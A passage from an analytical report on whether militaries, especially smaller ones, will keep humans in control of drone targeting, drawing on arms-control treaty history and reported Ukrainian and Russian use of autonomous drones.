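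A rough calculation supports this. The illustrative crew makes six hits a day with ten guided drones, or sixteen with forty drones that search for their own targets. If each drone costs $600 and the crew costs *L* dollars a day, a hit costs 1,000 + *L*/6 dollars with human target selection and 1,500 + *L*/16 dollars without it. Human selection is therefore cheaper per hit when the crew costs less than $4,800 a day, and a poor army's wage bill for one crew should be far below that.

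But *L* includes training and replacement as well as wages. If an army spends $50,000 to train a crew that survives ten days at the front, training alone costs $5,000 a day, and autonomous search is cheaper. Low wages therefore favour human control mainly in wars where pilots live long enough to spread the cost of their training over many days.

Low wages also do not guarantee a supply of pilots. Cannon describes a shortage of trained operators, and Ukraine had the same problem early in Russia's full-scale invasion. A Ukrainian soldier told Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare*, that in 2022 anyone who could fly a drone was worth their weight in gold.

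Such shortages can ease fairly quickly. Lyammouri and Milnes found that the share of basic operators among the armed groups they studied fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Instruction can also come from abroad. African militaries and armed groups appear to be acquiring more Ukrainian know-how, according to allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026). If insurgents can train better pilots within a year, a government with foreign instructors probably can too, and it would then have less need for software to replace pilots.

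### Weapons that hit their own side

Horowitz's most direct argument for restraint is that commanders want weapons they can predict. In the interview with Schneider, Horowitz describes militaries as fairly conservative about weapons, because an unreliable one can get its own users killed. Even a general who cares nothing about civilians does not want a drone to attack friendly trucks. *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* similarly cites an accident with an automated weapon to warn that such weapons can hit even the people meant to control them.

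There is some precedent for owning an automatic mode and seldom using it. By Horowitz's count, about forty militaries have deployed weapons with autonomous functions since the early 1980s. One such weapon is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. A person normally controls it, and Horowitz explains that the operator switches to automatic when too many threats are incoming for a human to track. But a ship at sea has few friendly or civilian objects around it that the gun could mistake for a missile, so the Phalanx's record is weak evidence of how an army would use a drone over a contested town.

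Horowitz is mostly describing the American military, and concedes that there may be others "we should worry about." The American incentives work because testing reveals a weapon's faults before it is used in battle. Without testing, a commander may know only what the seller claimed, and might use a drone without knowing how often it fails. But the lack of tests could also encourage caution. Horowitz values the Pentagon's reviews partly because they reassure operators who might otherwise hesitate to use a weapon, so operators who don't trust an untested drone might not use it.

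Fear of friendly fire is still the best reason to expect an army to keep human control after buying autonomous weapons, at least near its own troops. This reason is weaker where the army has no soldiers, and the government may not care who else is there. It will also weaken as the software improves, because it favours human control only while people are more reliable than machines. Commanders will compare a drone with the pilots they actually have, and Horowitz accepts that a machine that aims better than a tired 18-year-old would be the better weapon.

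### Rulers who fear a coup

A ruler who fears a coup wants personal command of the armed forces, and might refuse to delegate any of that command to a machine. A coup usually needs many people to cooperate, but a colonel with a store of drones that need few operators could manage with fewer accomplices. This argument is an inference, as no published version of it seems to exist for autonomous weapons.

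However, Horowitz argues in a 2018 article that autocracies do not trust their people and so are attracted to algorithms that take over some military decisions. These algorithms would reduce their reliance on soldiers, who might change sides or refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

A ruler could act on both motives at once, because they apply to different decisions. The presidential guard could keep the drones locked up and launch them only on the president's order, and the drones could then select their own targets. A suspicious ruler would like to remove a lieutenant's freedom to choose whom to attack or spare. If a ruler fears a coup, we should expect autonomous weapons to reach ordinary units slowly and the ruler to control launches tightly, but we have little reason to expect a person to choose each target.

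## The case that treaties and export rules can slow the spread

Supporters of binding rules think outsiders can make some autonomous weapons illegal, disreputable and hard to buy, and that this would affect even armies whose governments never sign a treaty. Their argument does not depend on commanders being cautious.

The most detailed proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. It has called for new rules on these weapons since 2021 and explains its reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

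### Two bans and a list of limits

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons if their users cannot understand, predict and explain what the weapons will do. It expects this ban to cover some swarms and weapons that use machine learning. Taken literally, that would include most modern target-recognition software, although the ICRC's main worry seems to be software that keeps changing after activation. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

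Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian property are present. The rules would limit how long and how widely a weapon may search and how many attacks it may make. Where feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off; otherwise, it would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

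The proposal follows from the fact that a user cannot say in advance what the weapon will hit, because it reacts to a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC concludes that a commander must judge before launch whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period. That is feasible for warships but much harder for people, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded after the launch becomes a protected person. It is also hard for objects that count as military only because of how someone is using them, such as a farmer's pickup that fighters have borrowed.

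Under the proposed rules, a loitering munition could spend forty minutes searching a stretch of road for military trucks, but only if no civilians used the road. An army fighting insurgents who travel on foot or in pickups could use almost no autonomous weapons against them, while two armies with tanks could still use some against each other. The rules would therefore be strictest in the kind of war many smaller militaries fight. They would not restrict terminal guidance, because the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous for that feature alone.

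The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots backs the same structure in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. Days before a UN conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The ICRC (2026) had wanted a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the conference did not agree on one.

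### Why a weaker state might want the rules

A state that would lose an arms race has an interest in preventing one. If a poor state and a richer neighbour both drop human control, the neighbour will probably have better software, more drones and somewhere to test them. A ban that both obey would spare the poor state that contest. This is an inference, but it fits some governments' stated concerns. The ICRC cites a 2023 declaration by Caribbean governments when it discusses the risk that autonomous weapons will spread and that people will misuse them even outside wars. Those governments have more reason to fear armed gangs than foreign armies.

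Clear rules would also help armies with few lawyers. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of every new weapon, but governments disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. An officer without legal training can more easily tell whether an autonomous drone targets people than whether it allows "appropriate" human judgment.

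Some weak states may see autonomy as a way to offset a stronger enemy's numbers, as Ukraine did with drones. They would be worse off if they obeyed a ban and their enemies did not, so a treaty's value to them depends largely on whether it also restrains states that don't join.

### How a treaty can affect states that have not joined

A treaty can make a weapon shameful to use, and American policy on anti-personnel mines is the usual example. The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws mines that a person sets off by stepping on or approaching them. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the country still produced no new ones, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave none to other countries until 2024.

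The treaty does not explain all of the restraint, because the American moratorium on exporting mines dates from 1992, five years earlier. The restraint was also reversible. President Biden's administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets American forces use mines without geographic limits.

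A treaty can also limit what suppliers sell. The mine treaty forbids members to transfer mines to anyone, so a non-member cannot legally buy them from a member. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would matter especially to smaller militaries, because they import many of their drones. If a supplier had joined the treaty, its buyers would get only models that complied, whatever their own governments thought of the treaty. Governments could also add this condition to their existing supplier agreements.

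Donors could also make aid depend on compliance, but there is little sign that they do so under the mine treaty. Ukraine, a member, missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, and Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign against mines, found growing indications that Ukraine was using mines. In 2024 it still received $252.4 million, a third of all international funding for mine clearance and related work. Donors had good reason to keep paying, because Russia has mined Ukraine extensively and cutting the money would have endangered civilians. They may face the same dilemma with any government whose population needs help.

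Banks and insurers may avoid companies that make a banned weapon, even if the company's own government has not joined the ban. But a government contract can outweigh this commercial pressure. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known maker of cluster munitions had stopped production, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026).

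If enough makers stop producing a weapon, states outside the treaty that bans it have fewer places to buy it. Landmine Monitor lists twelve countries, all non-members, that still make anti-personnel mines or have not ruled it out, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing them now. For cluster munitions, UN News (2025) counts eighteen countries that have stopped production and seventeen that continue or reserve the right to. All of the eighteen except Argentina have joined the treaty. Those figures show that members keep their promise but are weak evidence that the treaty changed what producers outside it do.

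### What happened after three earlier bans

The ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), is the most successful of the three. The ICRC attributes its success to governments banning the lasers before any army had fielded them, so no army had to give them up. That also makes the case hard to interpret, since armies may not have wanted the weapon much.

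It is too late to ban all autonomous weapons before their first use. According to the ICRC, armies already use some, typically against missiles, radars and warships. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could still take effect before they are widely used, but disputed reports of autonomous attacks on people in Ukraine suggest there may not be much time.

Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison because they were already in wide use and because the ICRC regards them as simple autonomous weapons, set off by a sensor rather than a person. Governments restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996 before most chose a complete ban. Since then, 94 members of the ban treaty have finished destroying their stockpiles, which totaled more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor. The ICRC also credits the treaty with greatly reducing the number of victims.

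Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Just over half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The latest monitoring found new mine use by the governments of Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, which have not joined, and Ukraine, which has.

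The treaty members whose enemies lay mines are more relevant to smaller militaries. Armed groups used mines in Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and several other African member states, yet the monitors list none of those governments as users. This suggests that armies do not always copy their opponents. But mines may be of little use to an army chasing mobile insurgents across its own territory, so these armies may not have needed the weapon the treaty forbids.

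The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions covers bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Mines Action Canada reports that 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million of these weapons, containing 179 million smaller explosives. According to UN News, only ten countries have used cluster munitions since the treaty was agreed, and none was a member. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them in 2025, and the weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people that year, according to the Danish newspaper B.T. (*Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025*, 2026).

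Transfers between non-members have continued too. The United States announced at least seven deliveries of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). Handicap International reports that North Korea appears to have supplied Russia. It also reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions.

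Thailand has joined the mine treaty but not the one on cluster munitions, which allows an unusually direct comparison. It used cluster munitions in 2025. In July of that year it publicly accused Cambodia, also a member of the mine treaty, of laying mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denied it, and monitors have found evidence of mines but have not confirmed who laid them. A single case cannot establish that the treaties caused Thailand to treat the two weapons differently, but it is better evidence about smaller militaries than American policy is, because both countries are middle-income states in a real dispute.

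### The states that left

Since 2025, several European governments have decided that they can no longer accept these bans. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) describes Lithuania's exit from the cluster-munition treaty as the first by any state. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) lists the dates on which five countries then gave formal notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. Each exit took effect six months after the notice.

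| State | Treaty | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Anti-personnel mines | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Anti-personnel mines | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia or lie close to it, and all cited the threat to their security. Poland and Finland also plan to make millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026), and Abramson reports that Lithuania plans to produce them too.

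No low- or middle-income state appears to have followed them in leaving the mine treaty by late November 2026. Ukraine came closest. The treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

Poorer states have mostly moved in the other direction. Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands recently joined the mine treaty, which now has 162 members, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Nigeria and South Sudan became full members of the cluster-munition treaty in 2023 and 2024. When the mine treaty's members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak.

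The withdrawals fit the stag hunt, in which a state observes a limit until it expects its rival to ignore that limit. Russia never joined the mine treaty and uses mines heavily, so its neighbours had particular reason to leave. Most poorer members do not face a comparable enemy, so their commitment to the ban has been tested less. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably come under strain first in the few places where two hostile armies both expect to use such weapons.

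### Why autonomy is harder to ban

Target-selection software leaves no stockpile that inspectors can count or engineers can blow up, as they can with mines and cluster munitions. A government could delete the software in front of inspectors and reinstall it the next day.

Violations would also be harder to prove. Monitors identified some cluster munitions used in Ukraine in 2025 as North Korean, though they could not date the deliveries. A drone's wreckage may reveal its maker but not whether a pilot or software chose the target. Stigma depends on such evidence. Mines also injure farmers and children for decades after a war, which keeps the harm in public view, whereas the victims of an autonomous drone look no different from those of a piloted one.

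Earlier bans left armies with legal alternatives. Anti-vehicle mines and lasers that damage equipment remain lawful, which the ICRC cites to show that protecting people need not block related technology. With autonomous weapons, a software change can turn the legal alternative into the banned weapon. A drone that lawfully searches for tanks may need only a new target profile to search for people. The cluster-munition treaty even favours some autonomy, because it exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosives if, among other conditions, each explosive detects and attacks a single object. The ICRC counts munitions that find targets with their own sensors as autonomous weapons.

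Reducing the number of factories may not reduce the number of weapons, either. Improvised mines, many of which armed groups build themselves, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type, according to Landmine Monitor. Target-selection software is easy to copy and may spread similarly. A supplier in a member state could remove the search function before export, but this would restrain the buyer only until someone else provided the code.

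## What the war in Ukraine has changed in practice and doctrine

People who expect human control to erode and people who doubt it both cite the war in Ukraine. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both let software steer some drones on the final approach to a target. Ukraine also lets some interceptors attack incoming drones without a person's approval. Far fewer reports describe software choosing ground targets, and the evidence for the two best-known cases has important gaps.

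### Hit rates under jamming

Jamming tends to cut off the pilot's control of an ordinary FPV drone just as it closes in on its target. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or gun by blocking radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also cut the radio link. Even when the link holds, a delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

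Terminal guidance gets around jamming because the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammer's range and let software fly the drone the rest of the way. Target-recognition software once worked only up to about 300 metres from the target, barely beyond the jammer's range. By early 2025 it worked at an average of one kilometre in combat and could reach two in good conditions.

The table lists the hit rates that Bondar's interviewees reported and a figure from Yaroslav Azhnyuk in The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, makes guidance modules.

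| Who was flying | Hit rate without guidance | Hit rate with guidance | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Ukrainian crews | 10–20% | 70–80% | 5–10 without, about 1.3–1.4 with |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | no separate figure | 2–3.3 without |
| One brigade using The Fourth Law's modules | 20% | 80% | 5 without, 1.25 with |

Soldiers and manufacturers gave these figures in interviews, and none appears to come from a controlled trial. Azhnyuk's are preliminary results for a product he sells. CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, but the ranges it gives imply anything from 3.5 to 8. The standard for a hit is also loose, since the software will usually reach a tank but not necessarily its weak spot. Still, interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the range, so the improvement is probably large.

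Guidance seems to help less skilled pilots most. If a guided drone hits 70 to 80% of the time regardless of who flies it, guidance multiplies a highly skilled pilot's hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7 and a typical crew's by at least 3.5. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Many smaller militaries have few trained pilots, so they have a strong reason to buy guidance modules.

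In Bondar's account of the VGI-9, a widely used module, the pilot still chooses the target. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches the video feed, confirms a target by eye and switches on the lock. The drone then needs no further input, though the pilot can adjust its aim towards a weaker part of the vehicle while the link holds. If the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, which is long enough for a soldier to surrender or a civilian car to pull up beside the target.

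In 2024 Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. The Kyiv Independent has since described AI, mostly terminal guidance, as fairly standard on FPV drones. Nobody seems to have published a count for late 2026, but modules that cost $50 to $100 are cheap enough for wide use.

Some of the same software can do more than follow a target. By early 2025 a Ukrainian kit called ZIR could detect infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, according to CSIS, and its maker was working on missions in which a drone would find and attack targets inside a set zone. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described a more recent example, the Bumblebee, from a company owned by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Its software can pick out a target from a library of known types, lock on and guide the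 drone to it, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). It is unclear from the soldiers' description whether "without a pilot" means that the drone searches alone or only that it finishes an attack after losing its link.

### The test near Chasiv Yar

Around the middle of 2024, Ukrainian soldiers reportedly launched ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut, with software set to attack anything it found in an area. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, gave this account to *New Scientist*, and it became public on 10 June 2026. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets unaided.

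The ten drones had no link and sent back no video, so nobody watched the attack. Soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, people chose only the area and the time, and software chose every target, including human ones, which puts people fully out of the loop. This goes further than 2023 reports, cited by dev.ua, that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles on their own but not infantry. His remark that "everything it sees will be killed" suggests that the software did not distinguish fighting soldiers from wounded or surrendering ones.

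The evidence is thin, however. As of August, Kokhanovskyy's statements were the only evidence that soldiers had died this way, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed them. He has a commercial interest in the technology because he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors. The published accounts do not name a unit or give an exact date. Later drone footage can show bodies and a damaged truck, but near a town under constant attack it cannot easily show which weapon hit them or what the soldiers were doing at the time.

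Sources also disagree about why Ukraine did not repeat the test. Kokhanovskyy says government restrictions have held the project back. An academic whom *New Scientist* interviewed concluded instead that the test must have shown that drones work better with people in the loop. The reported results give the academic's view some support. If the two soldiers and the truck were the only targets hit, ten drones achieved about three hits, a far lower rate than Ukrainians report for guided drones with a pilot. But several drones may have attacked the same target, and nobody knows how many targets the area contained.

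If a rule requiring human control stopped the project, it restrained an army under extreme pressure, and a similar rule might restrain smaller militaries. If the project stopped because the drones performed poorly, the restraint will last only until the software improves. Kokhanovskyy is again the only source for the claim that a rule stopped it, and as a manufacturer who wants looser rules, he has a reason to blame them.

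### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The Molniya is a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers first built it in garages, and the Russian state then paid for mass production, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026).

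*The New York Times* reported in August that the drone had chosen its final target itself. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report, Ukrainian investigators believe operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left software to choose what to hit there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone's developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching a tank.

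The drones the investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wrecks contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which Nvidia identified from photographs. These are civilian parts that Russia can get through resellers. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so experts could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that listed the kinds of object it should attack.

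But not all of these findings are evidence that the drone selected its own target. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates also needs no antenna, and a computer that compares the ground with stored images may only be navigating. The code is the crucial evidence, and only Ukrainian experts appear to have examined it. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the one that killed the three civilians.

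Even if the Ukrainian findings are correct, software controlled much less in Zaporizhzhia than in the test near Chasiv Yar. A person chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software chose a point within it. Whether that makes the Molniya an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software did something close to terminal guidance, but if it was a particular tank, the software selected it.

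Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a person in the loop. That accurately describes the last stage, since nobody could approve or stop the strike, but it can mislead readers into thinking that software chose the victims. According to The Insider, the drone hit them because it navigated badly, and the decision that put civilians at risk was to send an explosive drone to a petrol station. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building or broken off the attack after seeing people.

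Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from another Russian drone, the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries or if investigators had documented them less well. Ukraine has reported Russian tests of such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and had found similar wreckage before the July strike killed three people.

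### Ukraine's rule on the final decision

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the last stage of an attack, according to UNITED24 Media, a government-backed Ukrainian outlet. On its face, this requires stricter human control than American policy does.

Other descriptions of the rule differ. The website dev.ua describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel, which would not cover attacks on trucks and tanks. Mako, in Small Wars Journal, describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of attacks on any target. Read literally, Mako's version would forbid the terminal guidance that Ukraine buys by the thousand, so it cannot be exact.

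The ministry does not appear to have published the rule's text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers vehicles, whether it binds commanders or only the officials who buy weapons, or who can grant exceptions. The rule comes from the ministry, not an act of parliament, and in early 2025 Ukrainian law and policy did not define an autonomous weapon. UNITED24 Media says in the same article that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. That could be consistent with the rule if the ministry has a prohibition but no procedure for deciding when to relax it.

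That legal form makes the rule easy to change. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said decision-makers were discussing looser rules with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware. If the text stays unpublished, nobody outside the government will see any change.

Ukraine may already have made exceptions. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. The systems may target only vehicles or equipment, which the narrower version of the rule would allow, or the ministry may have exempted the tests. It is less likely that soldiers were ignoring the rule, because Fedorov had recently run the ministry that made it.

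Fedorov had pushed openly for more autonomy. He said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". According to The Cipher Brief, he planned to let pilots work from anywhere in the country at first, and ultimately aimed for full autonomy. President Zelenskyy dismissed him as defense minister in July. In September, Fedorov announced a private initiative, the Army of Robots, to replace people on the battlefield (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). It is not clear that his departure changed the ministry's policy.

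### What people still do when software helps to choose

In public, the ministry is more cautious than Fedorov. In March 2026 it opened the Defense AI Center A1 to bring AI into the armed forces faster. The centre's chief, Danylo Tsvok, calls AI an asymmetric answer to Russia's larger numbers, and the centre says its approach keeps a human in the loop, according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026). But the centre expects AI to help at every stage of an attack, from recognising the target to checking the damage.

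Under that plan, a person still gives the approval, but bases it mostly on information from software. Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators are under almost constant pressure to defer to a faster system. The Cipher Brief suggests a way to test this opinion. Commanders could record how often operators overrule the software, and treat an approval rate close to 100% under heavy load as a warning. Ukraine does not seem to have published such figures for Avengers or any other system, so outsiders cannot tell whether its operators are exercising judgment or approving by habit.

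Ukraine is also using its combat footage to improve the software. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to twelve British defence companies will be able to train AI on five million frames of this footage inside Avengers Labs, a platform that keeps the data under Ukrainian control. A separate Ukrainian programme gives more than a hundred companies footage of aerial targets to train software to hunt drones. In *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), the head of the AI centre says that the side whose system has more data and interprets it better will gain the advantage.

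More footage should help software recognise equipment, but it may help much less with the decisions that matter most to civilians. Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian systems could tell a tank from a person but could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. She blamed the cheap analogue cameras that had recorded most of the data. Better cameras would show uniforms and weapons more clearly, but they would still not show whether a man in a field jacket is a fighter or a civilian. An army fighting insurgents has to make that distinction far more often than Ukraine does.

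### Interceptors and shared operators

Ukraine has most openly given up human approval of individual shots in air defence, as with its Octopus interceptor. Russia's Shahed drones arrive fast, over a huge territory, and some now manoeuvre to avoid interceptors, so software that reacts immediately has an advantage over a pilot watching delayed video.

Autonomous drone interception is a recent change. Azhnyuk told The Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian interceptors still relied on a pilot and lacked AI. By June 2026, his company had presented an autonomous interceptor, the Zerov-8, and dev.ua had reported that Ukrainian interceptors had begun to shoot down Shaheds on their own. A Polish-Ukrainian company has also built a turret that catches FPV drones in a net without human intervention.

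Interceptors now account for nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills and succeed up to 95% of the time with AI assistance, according to UNITED24 Media. Those figures do not show how many interceptors choose their own targets, and some manufacturers still keep a person in the decision. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports, for example, that Kokhanovskyy's planned 64-drone battery requires a person at the last step.

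The Octopus interceptor would break the ministry's rule if the rule covered every kind of target. Ukraine's practice better fits a narrower reading, in which the rule protects people. Interceptors attack uncrewed targets, so their use is weak evidence that Ukraine would let software choose soldiers or vehicles as targets.

The shortage of people has also led Ukraine to assign several drones to one operator. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has done this with five bomber drones. The operator gives up most of the flying, but whether they also give up target selection depends on the mission. If planners pick five bunkers before take-off, one person can supervise the raid and people still choose every target. If the bombers have to look for moving vehicles and all find one within the same minute, the operator has twelve seconds for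 each decision and will probably rely heavily on the software's suggestions.

This arrangement may be the most relevant to smaller militaries that lack pilots, because it lets a few trained people do more without formally removing them.

### What Russia has declared

Russia appears to have published no equivalent of Ukraine's rule. In April 2025 President Putin described AI as the defining factor in future weapons, and two months later he ordered planners to include it in the country's next ten-year armament programme, which is classified. In March 2026 the government proposed an AI law with rules on liability, transparency and users' rights. CSIS reports that the draft exempts defence and security. If adopted, it would take effect in September 2027.

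An earlier Russian policy draft endorsed a "human-centered approach" and a ban on harming people, but analysts found no mechanism for putting its principles into practice. None of the published documents that CSIS describes seems to require a person to approve an attack. Russia may have secret orders on the subject, but on the public record it never adopted a human-control requirement.

Russian practice varies more than that record suggests. The V2U drone is the clearest case of autonomy. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured examples found no equipment for operator control, but enough computing power to recognise targets. In combat the drones have flown through jamming, apparently chosen their own targets, and used visual markings to coordinate as a group. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Much of the evidence again comes from Ukraine, and outsiders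 have to infer from the drone's parts and behaviour that it chooses its own targets.

The Lancet, an established loitering munition that Russia uses widely, still seems to depend on people. Its maker has credited it with hitting fast sea drones, and one operator described a feature that "takes over and does the job" at the end of the flight. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the strike footage thought a person was steering. Usually, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects a target. The station then sends the target's position and image to the Lancet. CSIS's account is more cautious than the US Army War College's, which describes autonomous targeting on the Lancet.

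Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has advertised swarms since 2021. CSIS found no evidence that any had reached the battlefield, and by August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Written rules seem to explain only part of what the Russian and Ukrainian armies do. Russia has no known requirement for human approval, yet its crews still select targets for the Lancet, presumably because that works. Ukraine has such a requirement but is reportedly testing weapons that select their own targets. For smaller militaries without a written rule, the Lancet is mildly reassuring, since it shows that people can remain in the decision for practical reasons. The V2U shows that little prevents a military from removing human control once those reasons disappear.

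### Has human control collapsed?

The Cipher Brief argues that the war has made the loss of human oversight a "systemic reality" of modern combat. It cites the number of targets that Avengers finds, front-line units at only 50 to 60% of full strength, and drones, which caused more than 80% of enemy losses by the end of 2025. It also says that full autonomy remains rare and that most systems keep a person in or on the loop. Both claims can be true if oversight has weakened but not disappeared. But the article infers the weakening mainly from workload, and nobody has measured how well Ukrainian operators still judge the targets they approve.

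Reports of robots replacing soldiers can also make autonomy look more common than it is. In 2026 Ukraine captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and its ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) notes that people can steer such machines from a distance, as they did in a similar attack near Kharkiv in December 2024. Using robots in those operations kept soldiers out of danger, but soldiers still controlled the machines.

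But some of the strongest denials are out of date. In March 2025 CSIS wrote that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, and thirteen months later it judged that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones select their own targets, because they fly over so many civilians. Fedorov has since described tests of independent target selection in Crimea, though he may not have meant long-range drones.

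Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy and that Russia's V2U comes closest. A drone can fall short of that standard because people still plan its mission, yet choose for itself which truck to hit, and that choice is what matters for a human-control requirement.

The number of drones that select their own ground targets is probably still small. If Russia and Ukraine together launched a thousand a month, an assumption without direct evidence, that would be less than 1% of the drones Ukraine alone uses. Azhnyuk gave one reason why the number would be small when he told The Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but mass deployment was a different challenge. A small drone can carry only a small computer, and software that works over one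 field may fail in shadow, rain or a town.

Any such estimate could be too low, because autonomous attacks leave little evidence. Investigators learned what they did about the Molniyas only because several failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted. Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its own drones to stop Russia from copying it, which would also make them much harder to investigate. Each government has reason to publicise the other's autonomous weapons and say little about its own, and the account of the test near Chasiv Yar took two years to emerge.

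## How autonomous targeting reaches smaller militaries and what it costs

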